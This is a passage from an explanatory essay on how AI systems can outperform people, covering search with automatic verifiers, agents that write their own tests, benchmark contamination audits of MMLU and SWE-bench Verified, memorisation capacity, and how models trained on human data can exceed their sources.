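An AI system may try far more solutions than the number of programs its model writes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that themselves search for solutions. The language model is slow and expensive to run, but ordinary computers can run the programs it writes cheaply. If, for illustration, 1,000 such programs each tried a million constructions, together they would try a billion.

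People still write the problem description, supply a first program, and decide what deserves a high score. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. When such a system beats mathematicians' best result, the record is therefore partly due to human work.

### Why the search needs a verifier

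Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program.

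Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task suitable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as accept or reject them.

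The law is about training, but the same properties also help a trained model search for an answer. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check, and the system can keep a partial improvement because its candidate answers can be ranked. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, has all five properties.

Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to check are less likely to become popular.

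Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts help much less without a good verifier. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. The researchers then tried to select the correct answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best of these methods raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting fails when the correct answer appears once in a thousand attempts, because the model gives some wrong answer more often.

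Even a check that is nearly always right can accept mostly wrong attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the check accepts all correct attempts and 1% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, it accepts one correct attempt and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of what it accepts is correct. Making more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. A worker who makes hundreds of attempts at one of these problems is more likely to pass by luck than one who makes a single attempt.

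### Agents that write their own tests

An agent can sometimes build the verifier itself. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this process in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The agent first writes tests for the software it has to build. It then works for a long time, fixing whatever fails and extending the tests as it goes. It still makes poor decisions, but most of them show up as failed tests and do little lasting harm.

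Greenblatt ran agents on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going, and the code was low quality. He doesn't name the projects, so other researchers can't check his estimates.

He estimated that, as of March 2026, public models could complete half of such tasks when the work would take a human somewhere between a month and several years, as long as the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. That was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He expected the length for a 90% success rate to be much shorter.

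Greenblatt distinguishes three kinds of tasks: those an agent can check while it works, those only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks the difference between the first and second kinds matters more than the difference between the second and third. If he is right, an automatic score helps far more when the agent can use it during the work than when evaluators apply it only at the end.

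MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, shows what an AI agent's persistence can achieve. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is not a measured human baseline.

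The models had probably seen the original programs in training. But they also rebuilt some programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation, and failed to rebuild some for which it did find signs. The Decoder reports that one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. At the time, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI has since listed a best score of 98%.

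### Where good candidates come from

Repeated attempts do not help when a model's chance of success on each attempt is zero. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the eight Pythia models, an early open family, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspected that these models had seen too little code in training.

A computer cannot simply try every possible answer. There are about 10^198 ways to fill 100 characters with the letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10^27. Even a perfect way to check answers doesn't solve this problem. Anyone with a computer can check the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but for a suitably chosen number, no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary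 computer.

Hume used this weakness to design a replacement for the hiring exercise. The new puzzles require applicants to write the shortest possible program with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions. A program's correctness and length are easy to check, so an agent could make any number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and his colleagues confirmed that people could still outperform it on the others. Hume had deliberately chosen puzzles unlike anything the model would have much experience with.

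A shortage of ideas also limits systems built for search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that difficulty generating good ideas can hold back the evolution of programs in broader scientific fields, so its system researches a problem before changing any code. Greenblatt saw something similar when he asked agents to improve an AI research result that people had already optimised heavily. The agents made the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of human progress, and spent most of their effort on small adjustments.

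Even when a model wins by making many attempts, training guides its search by making it far more likely to write something that resembles a working program than a random string of characters. In Brown and colleagues' study, the small model Gemma-2B succeeded in only about one of every 5,000 attempts at contest problems. That rate is still far higher than random typing would achieve, and 10,000 attempts per problem were enough to solve 7.1% of them.

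*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the same account of AlphaEvolve. The language model uses knowledge of the field to propose changes, many of which look plausible but fail when run, and the automatic score guides the search. Building on partial successes can also raise p. A model with almost no chance of writing the final program from scratch may have a good chance of making the next improvement to a program that is already close to it.

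This reply is convincing, but it means that repeated attempts can't explain a win by themselves. Something must first make good solutions likely enough to appear in a realistic number of attempts. If training raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from one in a million to one in 100, the attempts needed for a 90% chance of success fall from 2.3 million to about 230. A model that only worked ten times as fast would still need 2.3 million attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly raises p on tasks it could already sometimes do, but in either case the good candidates come from what the model has stored or learned.

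## Memorised answers and breadth of knowledge

When a model finds a good solution within a few attempts, it may have memorised the answer from its training data. Or it may have learned so many facts and methods in training that it seldom has to work out anything new. Memorised answers make its score a poor guide to how it would do on new questions, but broad knowledge can be used again, at least on problems similar to those it learned from.

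A model that has read hundreds of law textbooks will get many bar exam questions right whether or not it has seen those questions before, so a high score doesn't show whether the model memorised the answers or has a broad knowledge of law. People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of the other.

### How test answers get into the training data

Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the public web, where many well-known tests are available with their answers. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list several ways test material can enter training data, a problem known as contamination. Web crawlers may collect the test's own files, or lecture notes and blog posts that discuss its questions. The example answers that developers use in later training may also include similar questions, and some developers may deliberately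 add test questions to raise their models' scores.

Developers can filter out training passages that share long runs of words with a test, but these filters miss paraphrases. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which such paraphrased test questions still affected performance.

A model doesn't store all of its training text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 open models whose training data is public. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 32 tokens exactly matched the original. The StarCoder models, trained only on code, reproduced up to almost 10% of the sampled passages, and rates differed by up to a hundredfold between model families.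 Within a family, larger models memorised more, but more capable families did not always memorise more than weaker ones.

Models are more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in their training data. According to a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Black Box*, removing duplicate passages from the training data reduces word-for-word memorisation. Models can also piece a passage together from several near-copies that partly overlap. A popular test is therefore more likely to be memorised than an ordinary web page, because many sites copy, quote and discuss the test's questions.

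### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct way to check for memorised answers is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers of frontier models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually search the web instead. A match means the model could have been trained on the question, but not that it memorised the answer.

Another method is to reword the questions. If a model depends on the exact wording, its accuracy should fall. Researchers can use this method on any model they can query, but a reworded question may be harder or less clear than the original.

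In mathematics, researchers can also change the numbers in a question, which makes a memorised answer wrong. For example, a test might ask for the average speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours, which is 80 km/h. If researchers change the question to 150 km in 2.5 hours, the correct answer is 60 km/h, and a model that still answers 80 has probably recalled the answer to the original question.

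Researchers can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. A wrong answer option is a good part to hide, because knowing the subject isn't enough to work out which mistake the question's author chose to include.

### An audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar used web searches, rewording and hidden text to examine MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, all now superseded.

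The web search covered nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in total. A question was flagged if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. This flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 18.1% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

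Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 5.4 percentage points to the models' accuracy in the science and mathematics subjects. However, they did not get this figure by comparing accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4:

0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 ≈ 0.054.

The estimate is therefore only as good as the assumption behind the factor.

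For the rewording experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used entirely different words, and the other described the key people, things or events indirectly instead of naming them. The correct answers stayed the same. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on the indirect ones. The drop varied by subject:

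| Subject | Original questions | Indirect questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5 |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8 |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 14 |
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 20 |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 20 |

The mathematics result is weak evidence either way. With about 17 questions and six models, a five-point drop is about five answers out of 100. The problems were reworded but their answers stayed the same, so a model that recognised a problem could still have recalled its answer.

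The overall size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper gives an average drop of 7.0 points, but the drops it reports by subject average 11.5. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them.

Reddy and Karmakar argue that accuracy fell most in law and ethics because those subjects are heavily contaminated, but their other results don't fit this explanation well. Science and mathematics subjects had the highest contamination rate in the web search, yet mathematics accuracy fell by only five points. The humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest rate. Legal and moral questions often depend on exact wording, so the indirect versions may simply have been harder. Reddy and Karmakar did not check whether people also found them harder.

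The hidden-text experiment used the same 513 questions as the web search. In one task, the researchers gave the models the correct answer, hid one of the wrong options and asked them to reproduce it. On average, the models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time and got at least half of the words 45.8% of the time. In the other task, they hid the longest important word in the question, and the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar count a question as contaminated if a model got at least half of the missing option's words or the exact missing word, which happened for 72.5% of questions.

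That figure probably overstates memorisation. The researchers compare it with the success rate of choosing words at random, which is close to zero, but a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. If three options are "supply rises", "supply falls" and "demand rises", the fourth is easy to guess too. A fairer comparison would measure how often the models fill in the gaps in new questions that no model could have seen.

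DeepSeek-R1 had the strangest results. It never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, but it produced at least half of the hidden option's words in 76.6% of cases. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the model had stored the gist of the questions without their wording. But in the rewording experiment, it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in how the researchers collected or scored its answers could explain all of these results.

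The audit is good evidence that the models were trained on some MMLU questions. It does not establish how much of their score came from recall, or whether they would score below human experts without it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The evidence that models have memorised answers is more direct for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

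OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included statements that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

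OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the official solution and up to 15 turns to draw out details. One model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the official solution or exact details of the task description. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and wrote out the corrected line of code.

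Some examples are weaker than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a programmer's comment word for word, but the official solution deleted those lines, so anyone working on the task would already have had them on screen. Claude had clearly memorised part of the project, which is less useful than memorising a solution.

OpenAI also looked for faulty tests. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description, so a programmer could fix the problem correctly but fail by choosing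 a different name.

Faulty tests like these make memorised solutions more useful. A model that has seen the official solution may know the required name, while a person working from the description has to guess it. The engineers' figure represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

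OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but it doesn't say how much their scores would fall without that advantage or how many tasks showed strong signs of contamination. Its audit therefore shows that models had memorised some solutions, but not that memorisation accounts for most of their success.

Evaluators can stop a model from looking up a solution more easily than they can stop it from remembering one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running the benchmark without internet access and deleting all changes made to the project after the problem was reported. Neither measure removes what the model learned in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

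OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. But *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a test with few memorised answers can still be a poor way to compare models with people.

### How much a model can store

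A model cannot memorise more than its weights can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this limit in small models. It first separates memorisation from general knowledge, because a model can reproduce a text without having memorised it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can write out 2¹⁰⁰ correctly without having stored that number.

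Their definition uses the length of the shortest description of a text, in bits. A text counts as memorised to the extent that the trained model makes this description shorter than general knowledge of the data already does:

memorised bits = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

Here x is the text, H is the length of its shortest description, θ is a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data, and θ̂ is the trained model. In practice, the researchers estimate the lengths from the probabilities that the two models assign to the text.

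To find the maximum a model could store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. As the amount of data grew, each model stored more until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,700 sequences.

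At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. It has room for only one bit per 520 tokens of training text. Even if each token compressed to just three bits, a figure assumed here for illustration, the model could store only 9.6 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of its training text, and would have no room for anything else.

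Other experiments gave lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which came from tests with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, but this is the most the models stored in the tests, and they might be able to store more.

| Source of the estimate | Material stored | Bits per parameter | Capacity with 8 billion parameters |
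|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts | 2 | 2 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB |

These are rough guides for large models. The biggest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiment had 20 million parameters, and the one in the example has 400 times as many. Developers of frontier models also often keep the number of parameters secret.

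Even so, the limit means that a model cannot be a database of everything it has read, though it could still have memorised a test. The answers to 10,000 four-option questions take up only 20,000 bits, less than a millionth of the capacity in the example. The model would need some more space to recognise the questions, but nothing close to its limit.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns. When the training set was large enough, they completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so this result may not hold for a test question that appears on hundreds of websites.

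### Why larger models know more obscure things

Size may also explain how frontier models learn so much about uncommon subjects. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on a mixture of 32 simple artificial tasks, some common and some rare. The small models briefly learned a rare task whenever it appeared, then lost it as training on the common tasks continued.

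Large models had enough capacity to learn the common tasks thoroughly. After that, further examples of those tasks barely changed the weights, so the models retained what they had learned about a rare task until the next example of it appeared. The researchers then added new tasks to the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Again, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

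This breadth has limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

### Crystallised and fluid ability

Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability, or skill stored from past learning, from fluid ability, or skill at working out something new. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks current models have high crystallised ability but lower fluid ability. They make up for this with very broad knowledge and with rules of thumb that mostly work within a single field.

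In people, knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems tend to go together, because everyone has limited time to learn and limited memory. Someone who knows a lot of law is probably also good at thinking through a new problem. A model can train for far longer and store far more, so its knowledge is weaker evidence of how well it handles new problems. Greenblatt thinks people who judge a model by its exam results as they would judge a person will often overestimate it.

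The LessWrong forum essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* develops this idea. Its author once thought an AI system with a human-level score on the SAT, a US college entrance test, would have human-level general intelligence. Models reached that score but remained mediocre at many other things. The essay describes a scale from simple rules that work in one situation to the ability to understand any new problem and invent tools for it. It doesn't claim that models only repeat what they have read.

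If models are nearer the crystallised end, their progress should depend on how much relevant training data developers can find or produce. The author predicts fast progress in programming and mathematics, where computers can generate practice problems and check the answers, and slower progress where real experience is expensive to collect. The author sees only about a 20% chance that this will seriously slow AI down.

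The essay also includes evidence against its own hypothesis. Models have become much better at chess since 2023, although their training data probably contains a similar number of chess games. Models also do better when they have longer to reason, which would be surprising if they were only applying simple stored rules.

The strength of the second point depends on how fluid ability is defined. *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence* defines an AI system's crystallised intelligence as its performance with very little thinking, and its fluid intelligence as the improvement it gets from thinking as much as it can. By that definition, Claude Opus 4.5 showed fluid ability when it found the missing trick in Anthropic's hiring exercise after more reasoning. But a commenter on the essay suggests that ways of exploring a problem can also become crystallised. A model may learn in training to check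 its work, try a simpler case or go back a step, and then apply these habits to a new problem.

This makes it hard to classify a success from the outside. Another comment on the essay concerns ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to be unfamiliar. While solving one, Gemini 3 referred to colours even though its input contained only numbers. The model had evidently encountered this kind of puzzle before, but it may not have seen this particular puzzle or stored its answer. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the past?*, use chess to try to separate recall from reasoning.

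### The topics that training covered

Others attribute the models' uneven abilities to what developers have trained them on. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model good at new problems in the topics it has practised. Outside those topics, it relies on the weaker ability it gained from pretraining. A model might therefore appear to adapt quickly in programming and slowly in a field where nobody has built practice tasks.

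The same argument applies to long projects. Developers train models on an enormous number of short tasks but hardly any that take days, so it is not surprising that models struggle when they have to learn and adapt over a longer period.

Greenblatt accepts part of this explanation but doubts that it is enough. He thinks people who had only done varied eight-hour school projects would probably manage a year-long one, struggling at first and then learning from the project itself. One reply is that students who have written only short essays find their first long paper difficult, and that people who are good at research projects have usually completed several.

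Both sides accept that people need far fewer examples than models do, but they disagree about how much this matters for long tasks. If models mainly lack practice, developers could fix much of the problem by training them on more topics and longer tasks. But if the main problem is that models learn slowly, they will keep falling behind people wherever the work differs enough from their training.

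People still outperformed Claude Opus 4.5 on Hume's replacement puzzles, which is consistent with either view. Neither the model nor the people had had much chance to practise that kind of programming.

### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Ruis and colleagues investigated whether models use answers learned in training or methods for finding them, by looking for the training documents that most affected the models' responses. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' training data.

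Each model received 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

The surest way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the two versions. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

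influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights. The term ∇L(x, θ) describes how the model's error on document x changes with the weights, and so how training on x would change them. The term ∇f(θ) describes how changing the weights affects the model's prediction of its answer. H, a matrix of second derivatives, accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a smaller, later stage of training. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

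For factual questions, the models often relied on documents that contained the answer. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained an answer to one of the steps, but these were not among the most influential.

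The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. For slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or program for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too, whereas most factual questions depended on separate documents.

These results support the breadth explanation over simple recall, but only for easy mathematics and for two models far less capable than today's frontier models. The researchers chose types of question that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They also sampled only a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they don't claim that models never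 recall answers from contaminated data.

### When a stored method is no longer a memorised answer

Recall cannot explain correct answers to problems that are really new. The AtCoder finalists and the OpenAI system faced problems that the organisers had kept secret, so the system could not have memorised the official solutions. Those who think models rely mainly on memorised material can reply that a new problem usually needs only a new combination of old methods. This is a good defence of the breadth explanation, but it is no longer a claim that the model recalled the answer.

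Suppose a training document states that the line through (2, 3) and (5, 12) has a slope of 3. A model that repeats this when asked has memorised the answer. If it can also recite the general formula,

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁),

it may have memorised the formula. But if someone asks about the line through (17, 4) and (29, 100), and no document contains that question, the model has to apply the formula to get 96/12 = 8. It cannot be reproducing the answer from a document, because no document has it.

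Researchers define memorisation as storing particular training content closely enough to reproduce it or its answer. This includes assembling a passage from several near-copies, because the result closely matches text in the training data, but it excludes combining two familiar methods to solve a problem nobody has published.

Some sceptics use "memorisation" more loosely. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2024) that language models work through "memorization and interpolation", meaning that they also fill in gaps between stored examples. If that includes every new combination of known methods, a mathematician who proves a theorem with textbook techniques is doing the same thing. The claim would then be almost impossible to disprove and would no longer distinguish models from people.

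The breadth explanation is easier to test. It predicts that models will do best on tasks whose methods appear in many documents, and that they will lose much of their advantage on unsolved problems or new games where familiar methods achieve little. Breadth alone cannot fully explain the AtCoder result, because the human finalists also knew the standard programming methods, yet the system chose and combined them better.

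## Learning from many people and from practice

Broad knowledge does not explain how a model could use familiar methods better than the people it learned them from. According to one argument, this should be impossible because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what people wrote, and a model that did so perfectly would write just as they do, mistakes included.

AI models can outperform humans on some tasks partly because they learn from a very large number of people, who know different things and make different mistakes. Developers also train models through practice, rewarding good results whether or not they resemble human work.

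Cunningham lists five ways a model that only imitates people could outperform them. It could cancel out their random mistakes (noise), answer each question as a specialist would (specialisation), or combine facts that no single person knows (interpolation). It could also start with better assumptions about which patterns are likely (priors), or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words (tacit knowledge).

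### Cancelling out mistakes

Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority answer is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the three people alone. With five such people, it is right 83.7% of the time. A model that learns which answer is most common and always gives it gets the same benefit.

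A majority vote does not cancel errors that people share. Suppose the three people all believe the same myths, which make them wrong on 20% of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each person still scores 70% overall, but the majority now scores only 76.6%, and adding more people who believe the same myths could not raise it above 80%.

A vote can also do worse than the best voter. If one of three voters is right 95% of the time and the other two 60% each, the majority is right 81.6% of the time.

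### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with chess in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that an imitating model does better than every source of its training data. Their data came from about a billion human games on the website Lichess. They trained small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and gave each model only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and the result, but never a board or the rules.

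How well such a model plays depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how it chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move with the probability it predicted. A lower temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one, which favours the most likely move. If the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it plays the first move 50% of the time at a temperature of 1, 66% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.1.

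Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to face any position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot transcend its sources. It makes each player's good moves and blunders as often as they occur in the data, so its average result is just the average of the players' results:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the highest Rᵢ.

At a low temperature, the model plays the most popular move instead, which works like a majority vote. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

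Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than five points in some positions.

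The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not varied enough. In common positions, players' moves varied less in the data with higher caps, which fits this explanation. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that a rating of about 1500 was the limit for such small models playing without a board.

The models must also have done more than count the moves players had made in the same position. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so there are no such moves to count, and a model has to rely on similarities between positions. Zhang and colleagues say the result is evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

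### Experts who write about what they know

A model can also outperform individuals by imitating different people on different questions. Cunningham's example is an image model that learns to recognise tumours from several radiologists. If a paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals' scans, the model could outperform either of them across the whole set.

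This works only if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. If there are equally many questions of each kind, both score 70%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a model that imitates the text faithfully will score

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

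If the two writers write equally often about both subjects, the model scores 70%. If each writes mostly about the other's subject, it scores 58%, worse than either writer. Cunningham suspects that people who write about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may often be the least accurate, so a model that imitates them would do badly too.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that must hold for a model to outperform two experts, a and b, in this way:

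E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, g is each expert's share of the text on that question, and E is the average over the test questions. The better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. In the first version of the lawyer and doctor example, the value is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both subjects. When both experts write equally often, the value is zero.

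Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection". They call the cancelling of errors "skill denoising" and the combination of several experts' knowledge "skill generalisation". To test all three, they took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced its names with fictional ones, so that no model could already know the answers. They then had simulated experts write sentences about this invented world and trained language models on those sentences.

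In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Because the experts' false beliefs differed, the correct answer was usually still the most common one. As in the chess experiment, this result depended on a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

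To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different ones. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own areas.

These experiments show what can happen under known conditions, but real writers are messier than the simulated ones, and many share the same misconceptions.

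### Combining facts that nobody has put together

Interpolation, the third mechanism, could let a model answer a question that no individual can. Cunningham demonstrates this with a linear model, and the same reasoning works with rents. Suppose one person knows that flats with a lift and a balcony cost €1,500 a month, and flats with only a lift cost €1,350. A second person also knows the first price, and knows that flats with only a balcony cost €1,400. Neither can work out the price of a flat with neither feature. If each feature adds a fixed amount, a model that learns from both people can:

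1,350 + 1,400 − 1,500 = €1,250.

Cunningham had found no clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately but no person could. Cunningham mentions GPT-3, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan although only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It could presumably give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew, but someone writing in another language may have known them, so GPT-3 may have been translating answers rather than discovering new ones.

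Abreu and colleagues tested this ability with questions that required combining facts from two experts. For instance, one expert might know who someone's mother is, and another might know where the mother was born. The model had seen each fact separately, along with examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer.

The model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. More varied wording in the training text raised its score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into skill selection, because the model then only has to recall one expert's fact at a time.

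The combined answers still follow from facts the experts already had. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, where a model develops an ability that none of its sources had.

### Predicting more than the writer knew

A model may need to know more than a writer to predict what the writer will say next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer, recorded the positions of the planets but never discovered the laws of their motion. A model that had to predict each new entry in his journal would do better if it could work out how Mars moves. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the model helped it work that out.

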